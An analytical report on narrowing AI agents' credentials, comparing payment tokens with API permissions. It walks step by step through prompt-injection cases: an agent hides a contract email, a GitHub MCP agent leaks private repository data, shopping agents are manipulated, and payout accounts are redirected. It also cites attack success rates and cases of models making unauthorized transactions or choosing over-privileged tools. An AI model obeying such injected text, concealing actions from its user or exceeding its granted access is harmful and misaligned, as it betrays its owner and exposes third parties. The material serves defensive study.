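Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Surapani and colleagues argue that for agents it should apply to the details of each call, including the recipient, file path and amount, and to how much data the call returns to the model. Limiting returned data matters little for card payments, because an approved charge returns hardly any information, but an agent's mailbox search can return years of correspondence.

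### ChatGPT Wallet

A recent payment product shows how narrow an agent's credential can be. OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, as ETV Bharat reported in *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026). OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and it works inside "dots", which are always-on agents in ChatGPT. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* and a report by The Paypers describe a purchase in much the same way:

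1. The user adds a card once.
2. When the agent is ready to buy something, the user sees the items, the total and the chosen card.
3. The user approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check, and the approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.
4. The card network issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
5. The agent pays with the token through the merchant's existing checkout. The card's bank and network assess the payment as usual, and the charge goes to the real card.

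Tyagi writes in *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex* that the approval screen also shows the merchant's name and any available shipping or recurring-payment terms.

Much of the protection comes from the network issuing the token only after the user approves. If a prompt injection takes over the agent while it is comparing headphones, the agent has no token to spend. But the mail placeholder works from the moment the owner connects her account, so a hostile message can make the agent use it while she is asleep.

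It is less clear how strictly the token itself limits charges to what the user approved. Help Net Security and The Paypers describe its number, security code and expiry date but don't mention a technical cap at the approved total. Without such a cap, a merchant could submit a larger charge, and the protection would come from the issuer's checks and the record of the user's approval.

OpenAI has limited the first release to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with eligible cards. It expects to let users approve purchases in advance at a later date, within a spending limit, a product category or a period of time. An agent with that approval could spend money without showing the user each order, so preventing unwanted purchases would depend more on the limits.

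### Limits written into the token and the mandate

The Agentic Commerce Protocol does specify a cap. OpenAI launched this set of rules for purchases through agents in September 2025, together with an earlier checkout feature in ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, each request for a token includes an "allowance" with six fields. For the headphones, they would contain:

- a reason, for which the only accepted value is one-time use
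- a maximum amount of 15,000 cents
- the currency, US dollars
- the identifier of this particular checkout session
- the identifier of the shop
- the time at which the token expires.

A payment processor or the merchant's own card vault issues the token and has to enforce its limits. According to *Agentic Payments integration with ACP checkout flow*, Adyen's version of the token fails if it is used at an unauthorized merchant, in another checkout session, or for more than the maximum amount. So if an assistant follows a hostile instruction to buy a $2,000 camera elsewhere with this token, the payment fails, even though the underlying card could have covered it.

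Adyen keeps the underlying card details in its vault and has the merchant submit the charge as an unscheduled payment on a stored card. Merchants use the same category for cards they keep on file and charge at irregular intervals. Adyen limits the charge by checking an allowance first, without changing the card account. A credential broker could similarly compare each request with a list of approved details before attaching a broad API credential, provided it understood the API well enough to find those details in the request.

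Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user allowed an agent to buy and within what limits. Google published the first version in September 2025 with three kinds of mandate. A cart mandate covers the exact items and price when the user is present. If the agent will shop alone, the user first signs an intent mandate that sets the conditions for a purchase. A payment mandate shows the card network and issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

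A signed mandate limits a purchase only if somebody checks the purchase against it before accepting the payment. For a cart mandate, this is a simple comparison of items and prices. An intent mandate can include a description in ordinary language, and software then has to judge whether a pair of headphones is what the user meant by "good for running". The signature shows that nobody altered the mandate after the user signed it, but an attacker may have misled the shopping agent beforehand. Mandates can also serve as evidence in a dispute.

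Mastercard is working toward similar limits. *Making agentic AI commerce a reality with embedded, trusted payments* (Fourez and Haymond, 2025) describes tokens that let an agent pay within permissions the cardholder sets. It also describes work with the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, on a credential that would confirm the amount, merchant and product. Fourez and Haymond are Mastercard executives describing their company's plans. Still, these payment systems have much in common, since the merchant, amount and currency fields mean the same thing in all of them.

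### How far API credentials can be narrowed

GitHub's access tokens can be quite narrow. Parkinson and colleagues consider a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting agents to tools and services. The assistant has to summarize the open issues in one repository, which requires only two read-only tools. But with an older "classic" token and its general repository permission, it can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository its user can access.

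A fine-grained GitHub token can grant just that access. But the user may next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and then to work in another repository. She can create a new token for each job or one token that covers all of them. A single token takes less effort but gives the agent authority it usually doesn't need.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a middle course. The agent would start with a small set of permissions and borrow others for a limited time, within bounds its owner sets. Each loan would use up part of a budget. They suggest a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, with a multiplier that rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination such as the lethal trifecta. The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three elements and 3 with two, and the system refuses the third outright. Giving a permission back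 would not reset the count within a session, because whatever the agent has read stays in its context.

The proposal would give an agent's owner something like a spending limit, but Parkinson and colleagues haven't yet shown how well it works. They also say that its costs are not estimates of loss. A card limit and the loss it limits are both in dollars, but reading a single document could be catastrophic and still use very little of an agent's budget.

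Access to email is harder to narrow than access to code, at least with the permissions providers now offer. On Gmail, the permission that lets a program archive messages also lets it read and send them. Li and colleagues describe a travel feature that needs only flight confirmations but has to request access to all of a user's email, because Gmail offers nothing narrower that would work. Google Calendar does have a narrower option, a permission that reveals only when a person is free or busy.

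Software between the provider and the app can do some of the narrowing without the provider's help. Li and colleagues built a hub that runs on the user's own phone or computer. It retrieves the data with the broad permission, filters it locally and passes on only what the app has declared it needs. The read-only proxy for GitHub code snippets worked on the same principle. In both cases the broad credential still exists, so the protection depends on the filter and on keeping the app or agent from bypassing it. Narrower requests may also have a commercial benefit. In Li and colleagues' test with 100 people, participants were 56% to 78% less likely to refuse them than the usual requests.

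OAuth Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), which the IETF published in 2023, lets software request permission for a specific action, described in structured data, instead of a general scope. One example in the standard is a payment of 123.50 euros to a named merchant's account, which is about as narrow as a token under the Agentic Commerce Protocol. A mail host could in principle define a request for permission only to archive messages from one sender.

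But each API provider has to define its own descriptions, so RFC 9396 supplies a common format but not the shared meanings that a card message has. Each provider also decides whether to support it. Li and colleagues say that such changes are difficult in practice because providers have to rework their APIs while keeping existing apps running. Nobody can require every mail host to adopt a new field the way a card network can require it of its members.

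Transaction tokens are less like single-use card tokens than their name suggests. Kasselman and colleagues describe how a service can exchange an incoming access token for one that covers a single transaction, with details such as the amount fixed. The service then passes this narrower token among its internal programs, so a thief who finds it in a log can't start another transaction or raise the amount. But the exchange happens after the access token has arrived. If a hijacked assistant uses a broad access token to request the wrong transfer, the transaction token will contain the details of that transfer.

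*Beyond OAuth* proposes a more ambitious system that derives the permitted operations and their details from the user's request. If the user asks the assistant to pay a $40 water bill, it can pay $40 to the water company and do nothing else. In the paper's benchmark, the system allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack. This is encouraging, but benchmark tasks tend to be clearer than real requests. For example, "Tidy up my mail" doesn't specify which messages to delete. Surapani and colleagues warn that such requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may result in broader permission than the user intended.

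### When no permission is the smallest

Even an owner with many permissions to choose from may be unable to identify the smallest one. This is easy with money, since a $150 token always allows less than an otherwise identical $500 token, but API permissions can't always be ranked this way. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, used tables published by Google and Microsoft to compare the operations that each permission covers. About 30% of the tasks built from Microsoft's table had at least two sufficient choices that could not be made any smaller, each allowing something the other did not. The figure for Google's services was 3.2%.

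One of the Google cases involves reading information about a project in BigQuery, a data-analysis service. One permission covers 286 operations in 10 services and lets its holder change BigQuery data. The alternative is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. An owner who fears tampering should choose the read-only permission, though the narrower one is probably better if the fear is leaks.

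Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the percentages don't measure how often working agents face this choice. They still show that "use the smallest permission" is incomplete advice for some jobs. Providers' risk labels may not help either. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4. Two permissions that would each let an app list and create permission grants are both rated 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses for particular operations) and the other reaches 11.

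### Evidence of excess permissions

Few studies directly measure how much authority deployed agents hold. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead surveys how clients log in to MCP servers, which offer tools to agents. It found 7,973 live servers on the internet, of which 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used fixed tokens or API keys and 30.45% used OAuth.

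A server without authentication isn't necessarily dangerous. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of them and found that most were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone who connected access more than 5,000 customer records. OAuth doesn't guarantee narrow permissions either, since a client can log in correctly and receive access to a whole mailbox. The survey shows that many servers don't identify who is calling, which is the first requirement for limiting an agent's authority, but it doesn't measure how broad the permissions are.

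Most evidence about how broad permissions are comes from related kinds of software. Li and colleagues judged that 50 of 62 apps using Google's OAuth permissions (81%) requested more access than they needed. They inferred the need from each app's description, so some apps may have had reasons the description didn't mention. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to code repositories) in which 99.8% had excess permissions. They also cite one vendor's finding that identities in cloud systems used only 1% of the permissions they held.

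None of these measurements covered AI agents, but there are reasons to expect agents to do no better. An app that displays photos has a fixed job, while an agent's owner may want it to do almost anything. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) reports that MCP applications often run with excessive privileges, and that suitable limits are hard to set in advance partly because of this general-purpose role.

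The set of tools can also grow after the owner has approved it. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), almost all the applications that connect agents to MCP servers make new tools available automatically. If a server's operator adds a tool for deleting repositories, the agent can start using it without the owner noticing, provided the credential already permits deletion. Most of these applications lack an easy way to restrict the agent to a safe subset of tools.

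Agents don't reliably choose the weaker tool on their own. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the models chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. In Xu's test, six leading models chose from a list of permissions, and in 99% of 1,708 decisions they picked an option that could not be made any smaller. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Unlike the models in the first test, Xu's were choosing among permissions laid out for comparison, and an agent in the middle of a job usually sees only tools.

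### Approving one action at a time

If a credential has to be broad, its owner can still insist on approving each important action. ChatGPT Wallet does this for purchases. For an API, the protection depends on where the approval is enforced. Many agents ask a question such as "Send this email?" and wait for a click. If the access token already permits sending, the click doesn't change what the mail host will accept, and a hijacked agent that can bypass the question can still send the email.

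Kasselman and colleagues therefore say that a click in the agent's interface isn't authorization by itself. The agent should ask the authorization server, which issues the access tokens, to contact the user separately, for example through a notification on her phone. The server grants the extra permission only if she agrees. ChatGPT Wallet follows a similar order. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol they recommend for contacting the user doesn't fit well when the need for approval arises partway through a job.

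Even with a well-built approval mechanism, the person has to understand what she is approving. How hard that is varies a good deal between a $150 order, an export of 4,000 database rows and a database migration.

The order is easy to check because the merchant, item and total fit on a phone screen, and the owner knows whether she wanted headphones. She may still miss a dishonest seller or a wrong model number. If the token has a cap, though, approving without reading can directly cost her at most $150.

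Suppose an employee asks an agent to export a list of last year's customers. The approval screen can state that the file will contain 4,000 rows, but she won't read them all. To judge the request, she needs to know which columns the file includes, how the agent selected the rows and where the file will go. The row count is a poor measure of the potential harm, since a leak of 4,000 medical appointments could be disastrous, while the same number of product codes may be worthless to a thief. If the API returns 100 rows at a time, the export takes 40 requests. Approving each one separately would be tedious and would hide the overall size, so a useful approval has to cover the whole export and set a limit on it.

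A database migration is even harder to approve. It is a script that changes how a database stores its information, perhaps by combining two columns and deleting the originals. A reviewer can read every line and still not know whether an old billing program depends on one of the deleted columns. The system can tie the approval to the exact script so that the agent can't substitute another, but that doesn't guarantee what the script will do when it runs. The reviewer would learn more from a trial run on a copy of the database than from any approval screen. An owner who can't read the script isn't in a position to approve it.

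Frequent requests also wear people down. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been sensible, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. The number of harmful requests they approved would be more informative. But someone who approves 93 prompts out of 100 has little reason to read the next one closely. A shopper may approve a few purchases a week, whereas an assistant tidying a mailbox could ask for hundreds of approvals in an afternoon. Grouping them into one request to "archive 340 messages" would interrupt the owner less, but could hide an important message among the rest.

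### Broad cards and narrow keys

This comparison uses an unusually restricted card token. Many people leave a card on file with an online marketplace, which can charge it again without asking them to re-enter anything. Subscriptions renew for years, sometimes at a higher price. Mastercard's tokens for agents can also cover recurring payments. The advance approvals that OpenAI plans for its wallet would resemble API scopes, since they would permit a category of actions for a limited period. An agent that controls a marketplace account and a card with a $10,000 limit has considerable authority, even if it never sees the card number.

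Some API credentials are narrower than any card token. A key that can only read a public weather forecast exposes its owner to little more than a usage bill. A calendar permission that reveals only free and busy times can embarrass someone, but it can't be used to take money. An owner might reasonably worry more about a $150 payment token than about that calendar permission.

Card and API credentials therefore differ in degree and in their defaults. Every card charge request must include an amount, and the credit limit or bank balance usually restricts the total even if nobody has set a cap for the agent. The loss is also in money, so a cap can be chosen in advance. An API request needs an amount only if the provider designed it that way, and a classic GitHub token that nobody has narrowed covers every repository its user can access.

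Better permissions would narrow this gap but not close it in every case. A mail host could offer a credential that sends one message to one approved address and expires a minute later. That credential would be as restricted as a payment token in its action, destination and time. But the message could still contain a trade secret, and the mail host has no field for the secret's value.

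## Agents that can be talked into misuse

Even if a credential only allows sending one message to one approved address, someone still has to decide what the message contains. If an agent decides, a stranger who can get text into the agent's input may be able to influence the decision.

Three different things can go wrong with a credential:

- A thief copies it and uses it himself, as when someone steals card numbers from a shop.
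- The rightful holder uses it because somebody has lied to her, as when a caller posing as her bank persuades her to move her savings to a "safe" account.
- A program uses it for a party who has no right to it.

Payment tokens and placeholders both protect against theft, because a thief can't use what he steals. They don't help when someone deceives the holder or misdirects the program, because the real credential still goes where it is supposed to go.

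When an agent obeys a stranger's email, the problem can be seen as deception or as misdirected authority. The first view suggests training a model that is harder to fool, while the second suggests checking what the agent requests, regardless of what prompted the request.

### The confused deputy

The idea of misdirected authority is much older than language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run. The compiler kept statistics on its own use, so the operating system let it write files in its own directory, which also held Tymshare's billing records.

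A customer could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler write to it because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records. The customer never had permission to change that file, but he could overwrite it by naming it to a program that did.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. The compiler had no way to specify which authority to use for a particular file. Tymshare's first fix was a new command that let a program select one of the two, but some programs needed more than two authorities.

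Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. Customers would hand the compiler a capability for their output file instead of typing its name. Since customers have no capability for the billing file, they can't hand one over.

Hardy considered it a sign of poor design that the compiler received the name of the file to write through one mechanism and permission to write it through another. A credential broker creates the same separation, because the agent chooses which message to delete and the broker adds the permission afterward.

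The agent is also easier to confuse than the compiler was. The compiler received the file name as a separate item and did the same thing with it every time. An agent receives its owner's request and a stranger's email as text in the same context, and either can change what it does next. Capabilities would help with some jobs, such as summarizing one code repository, because the owner could give the agent access to that repository only. But an agent that tidies its owner's mail needs access to the mail, including messages from strangers.

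### An injected instruction passes through the broker

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public contest to hijack agents. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message in the inbox tells the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. With a credential broker in place, the attack would go like this:

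1. The assistant asks for the inbox, and the broker attaches the real access token to the request.
2. The mail host returns the messages, including the fake marketing email.
3. The assistant follows the instructions in that email and writes a request to mark the contract email as read. It puts the placeholder where the token belongs.
4. The broker recognizes the assistant, confirms that the request is going to the mail host and attaches the real token.
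5. The mail host marks the email as read.
6. The assistant gives its owner a cheerful summary that doesn't mention the contract.

The broker and the mail host both worked correctly. The request in step 3 could be exactly the same as one the owner wanted. If she had said that she had already dealt with the contract, the assistant would have sent the same request. The two would differ only in why the assistant sent them, which the broker can't determine from the request alone. It therefore attaches the right credential, and the attack succeeds.

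A better broker of the same kind wouldn't help with this request. A broker that read the whole conversation might help, but it would have to judge the same hostile text that misled the assistant.

### A valid token that exposed private data

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a hijacked agent that used valid access to GitHub. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with several private code repositories and a public one, where anyone can report a problem. The attacker's report on the public repository contained instructions meant for an agent. The account's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus, connected to GitHub through its MCP server, to look at the open reports.

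The agent read the attacker's report and followed the instructions in it. It copied information from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the owner's private projects, a plan to move to South America and a salary.

According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent in the demonstration could reach the private repositories because it worked with the user's own account. The attack didn't require a bug in GitHub's server or a stolen token. A broker with a strict list of allowed hosts would have let the whole attack through, because the agent both read the private data and published it on GitHub.

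Invariant Labs recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs, and gives the example of a rule allowing one repository per session. Invariant sells software that enforces such rules, but this one would clearly have worked. It would also block legitimate jobs that involve two repositories, such as copying a fix from one project to another.

### Checking the details of each call

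Agent software doesn't usually come with rules like this switched on, if three widely known packages are typical. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which programmers use to build agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services.

Mellafe Zuvic looked for two kinds of control. Capability gating determines which tools an agent can use. (The term has little to do with Hardy's capabilities.) Per-call authorization determines whether a particular call may go ahead with its account number or amount. All three packages had capability gating by default, but none had a default check that refused a call unless its values passed. Programmers can add one. The audit didn't cover Stripe's own remote server, which may do more.

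To show the consequences, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool for changing the bank account that receives a merchant's payouts. The test used a mock-up of the merchant's system and a fixed instruction in place of a hijacked model's output. LangChain's default process followed the instruction and changed the account to the attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a checking program built for the paper. ScopeGate blocked it because the new account wasn't on the merchant's approved list.

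For each tool call, ScopeGate checks whether the tool is on its list of allowed tools, whether restricted values such as account numbers are on an approved list, and whether any amount of money is within a limit. Some actions also need a key that stops them from running twice by mistake. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error. No language model takes part in the decision, and the agent can't edit the lists.

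In tests, ScopeGate refused all 48 calls designed to slip past it. The tests had exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which accepted an amount that wasn't a number because it didn't count as above the ceiling. Another language model then spent 40 rounds trying to get around ScopeGate and received the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all 10 harmless calls. The program's own developer wrote these tests, which are small, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim that they rule out other ways around it.

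The paper also reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized call after reading hostile text. The average was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models, which a company might choose for high-volume work, and 18.9% for 15 flagship models, though some flagship models did badly. The test environment blocked the calls, so these figures measure attempts, not successful thefts. They also come from one person's set of scenarios.

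In a separate comparison of wordings, Gemma 3 12B never attempted the action when the hostile text was a crude request, but did so 57.1% of the time when the text presented the action as part of the user's task.

Per-call checks suit payouts because a merchant has only a few bank accounts and knows them in advance. The checks can limit an API's payouts to those accounts, much as a payment token is limited to one merchant. A mailbox is harder to protect this way. The owner could limit forwarding to people she already knows, but she'd have to make an exception whenever she met someone new. And no approved list would have stopped the assistant from marking the contract email as read, because she wants it to mark messages as read all day.

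### Misleading a shopping agent before the user signs

Google's AP2 checks purchases against mandates the user has signed. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested whether hostile text could interfere before the user signed. They built a shopping system that followed AP2, with four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes.

In the first attack, a dishonest merchant hid an instruction in a product description for the agent to rank that product first. The agent did so in all 10 trials. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request, such as a preference for a particular brand. In 10 trials without the hidden instruction, the rankings made sense. The mandates remained valid throughout.

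This attack would do modest damage in the version tested. The user still has to approve the cart, so she sees the shoes and the price, and the worst likely outcome is that she buys shoes she wouldn't have chosen from an honest list. Dishonest merchants have already caused similar harm with fake reviews. The attack would be more serious when the agent shops alone under an intent mandate, because nobody would see the cart before the payment.

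In the second attack, a malicious user tried to talk the system into revealing another customer's payment details. The system revealed them in 2 of 10 trials and made a partial attempt in 3 more. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 56%. The result reflects how the test system was built more than it reflects AP2. The system let a language model decide whose data to retrieve, though an ordinary program could have compared the request with the customer's login. Debi and colleagues recommend a check of this kind, outside the model.

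### Success rates in recent tests

Gemini 2.5 Flash isn't a recent model, and newer ones resist prompt injection better. In the contest that supplied the contract example, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models from late 2025. Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, hid it from the user in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

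Unlike a stranger sending an email, the contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they needed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that have to work in a single turn. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organizers have since rerun the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, and the target harms include unintended payments.

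Developers now also publish results for their own models. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and a VentureBeat report on an earlier Claude model. Each rate is the chance that at least one attack succeeds within the stated number of attempts.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
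| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |

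Gray Swan, a security company, runs the contest. The two developers may not have used the same attacks or safeguards, so comparing models from the same company is more reliable than comparing the two companies. Both companies' models improved a great deal. Claude Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In OpenAI's internal test, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, which powers the "dots" agents in ChatGPT.

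The setting and the attacker's persistence matter a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one environment, but in another it failed more than half the time when the attacker had enough attempts. Results also depend on which models are tested. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes older and smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. An owner would therefore need to know which model her assistant runs on and what it can read before she could learn much about her own risk from these figures.

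When Anthropic announced a browser agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, it described a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk. That seems right for an agent that reads mail from strangers every day, although most mail isn't hostile and most attackers are less skilled than the contestants.

### Authorized payment scams

Authorized payment scams are a better model for these attacks than stolen cards. The usual form in Britain is the authorized push payment (APP) scam, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money to an account the criminal controls. The criminal might pose as the victim's bank, a builder awaiting payment or someone selling a car that doesn't exist. The criminal never needs the victim's password, because the victim signs in, enters the amount and confirms the payment.

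Ordinary protection against unauthorized use depends on whether the account holder made the payment. If a thief used her card number, she can truthfully say that she didn't make it. In an authorized push payment (APP) scam, she is tricked into making the payment herself, and the bank's records prove that she made it. Better authentication doesn't help her because it only strengthens that proof. The owner of a hijacked assistant has a similar problem, because the mail host's records show a valid token and a well-formed request from an agent she connected herself.

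Unlike the scam victim, who believed the lie, the assistant's owner may never have seen the hostile message. She is more like an employer whose bookkeeper pays a fake invoice. In one test, which Mellafe Zuvic modeled on this kind of fraud, a payment agent received what looked like a routine update to financial details. Two cheaper models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini, each attempted the unauthorized payout in all 10 of its trials.

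Britain eventually dealt with APP scams by changing who pays. Refunds used to vary widely between firms. According to *The story so far*, from the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), customers were much more likely to get their money back from the 10 firms that had signed a voluntary code. In October 2024 the PSR made reimbursement mandatory for eligible payments and split the cost equally between the sending and receiving firms (PSR, 2026).

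The required refund is limited to £85,000 per claim. The PSR first proposed £415,000 but lowered the limit after industry objections, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. Firms can also deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who didn't take enough care, though vulnerable people have extra protection.

In the 18 months to March 31, 2026, the latest period covered by the PSR (2026), consumers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified. Victims in the qualifying cases got back £316 million, or 88% of their losses. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, but the rate varied a good deal. At one firm it was more than a quarter, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026).

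Frontier Economics also estimated that losses to comparable scams had fallen by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Losses fell most at the firms that had the most fraud beforehand, which suggests that the new rule was a cause, though the study couldn't control for everything else that changed. The PSR says there is no evidence that consumers became reckless in the way some had predicted.

Some results were weaker. The study covers only the rule's first year, and scams began to rise again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in cheaper forms such as fake sales. Losses to international scams outside the rule rose by £39 million a year. Across all APP scams, including those outside the rule, victims recovered 65% of their losses, up from 54%.

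The improvement came from a rule about who pays for fraud and had little to do with tokenization. The payments were genuine both before and after October 2024, but banks then had to pay for more of the mistakes their customers had been tricked into making, which gave them more reason to prevent those mistakes. The rule also depends on a consumer having been deceived, so it isn't obvious how it would apply to a payment that a hijacked agent made while its owner was away.

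### Getting a valid token by deception

Payment tokens are open to a related trick, often called card-enrollment fraud, when a phone wallet first receives its token. A criminal who has someone's card number tries to add the card to his own phone. The issuer sends the cardholder a one-time code to confirm that the request is hers. The criminal, perhaps posing as the issuer's fraud department, persuades her to read the code to him, and his phone receives a valid payment token.

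From then on, the token's protections work in the criminal's favor. The token is restricted to his phone, which correctly produces a fresh cryptogram for each purchase. The fraud falls somewhere between an APP scam and a stolen card, because the cardholder was deceived but didn't make the purchases. It doesn't damage the token vault or require the criminal to copy anyone's token.

API access has a close equivalent. A person who mistakes a malicious app for a calendar tool can approve it on her mail host's genuine sign-in page. The mail host then issues the app its own access token without involving any broker she uses for her assistant.

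An assistant can make this sort of fraud easier. If the issuer emails its one-time codes, a hijacked assistant that can read and forward mail could send one to a criminal, who could use it to add the card to their own phone without anyone having to deceive the cardholder.

### People are deceived too

People also fall for such tricks all the time. British consumers made hundreds of thousands of claims in 18 months, and nobody concludes that they shouldn't have bank accounts. An agent that makes fewer mistakes than the person it replaces could be an improvement, even if it is far from perfect. A good recent model might well resist a fake invoice that a tired bookkeeper would pay, but the contest figures can't show this because no human bookkeepers attempted the same scenarios.

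One reply is that an attacker can send the same hostile text to many agents at once. If it works on one mailbox assistant in 1,000, sending it to a million of them hijacks about 1,000. Copies of the same model also have the same weaknesses, whereas people's weaknesses vary.

There is some evidence that attacks that work on one model can also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the contest on other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. They also found a group of 63 nearly identical attack texts that had worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios, across nine models.

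But these successes were hand-picked, and the contestants had adapted each one to a conversation they could see. A real attacker would have to write one email that suited thousands of unfamiliar mailboxes. Most attacks didn't spread nearly as well as these. None of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten.

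Scammers can already send one email to a million people, but a person who is fooled usually has to do something else, such as call a number or make a transfer, and a criminal often has to spend time guiding her through it. A hijacked agent can read the message and complete the action in one turn, so the attacker's labor no longer limits the number of victims. However, a developer can train a new model to resist an attack and update every agent that uses it, which no bank can do for its customers.

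Another reply is that an agent, unlike a person, acts without pausing to reconsider. British banks have added targeted warnings and more checks on risky payments to prompt customers to pause. A customer who is about to send her savings to a stranger may then stop or ask a relative.

But whether an agent pauses for approval depends largely on how its operator sets it up. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Adding a policy that told the model when to stop and get the user's approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. These tests weren't mainly about prompt injection, and the policy works only if the model follows it. Users can also remove the pause. At the time of the GitHub demonstration, Claude Desktop asked for confirmation of each tool call by default,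 but Invariant Labs says many users had already chosen "Always Allow".

The policy helped more with payments than with data. For GPT-6 Astra, the data leak rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. A purchase is an obvious moment to stop and ask, but an agent may not recognize that a routine-looking message contains something private.

A bank that pauses a payment also has to question the right party. When it asks a customer whether someone told her to make the payment, she can compare the question with what the caller said and start to doubt the caller. If an agent is making the payment, the question may go to the agent, which still has the stranger's instructions in its context and might answer no. To get a useful answer, the bank would have to ask the owner through a channel the agent can't read or reply to.

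## Fraud scoring by a party outside the client

A bank can't question a customer about every payment. It has to pick out the few that look wrong, usually in a fraction of a second, and it can't rely on the shop to do that. This screening is part of what makes card misuse tolerable, and a payment token doesn't provide it. An agent's owner would need someone to screen API requests in a similar way, accurately enough that people don't turn the screening off.

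### From a risk score to a decision

If the assistant submits the $150 charge for headphones through Visa's network, Visa calculates a risk score and passes it to the issuer. Visa says in a brochure for issuers that it scores every transaction on its network in real time. According to a Visa product page, the calculation takes less than a millisecond and uses up to 400 attributes of the transaction. Visa's *Risk Essentials* puts the number of attributes at more than 500 and says the score can use up to two years of the account's history.

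The history matters because the same charge can be ordinary on one card and odd on another. Headphones are a plausible purchase for a customer who buys electronics every month, but a 3 a.m. purchase from an unfamiliar device is more suspicious on a card that has only ever paid for groceries in one town. For online purchases, Visa also offers a model that analyzes an account's transactions in sequence.

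The issuer still has to decide what to do with the score. Visa's software lets each issuer write rules that combine the score with more than 70 other details of the transaction. For example, a rule might decline any online charge above $500 that has a high score and comes from a new device. The issuer can test a rule before using it and can flag payments for an employee to examine later.

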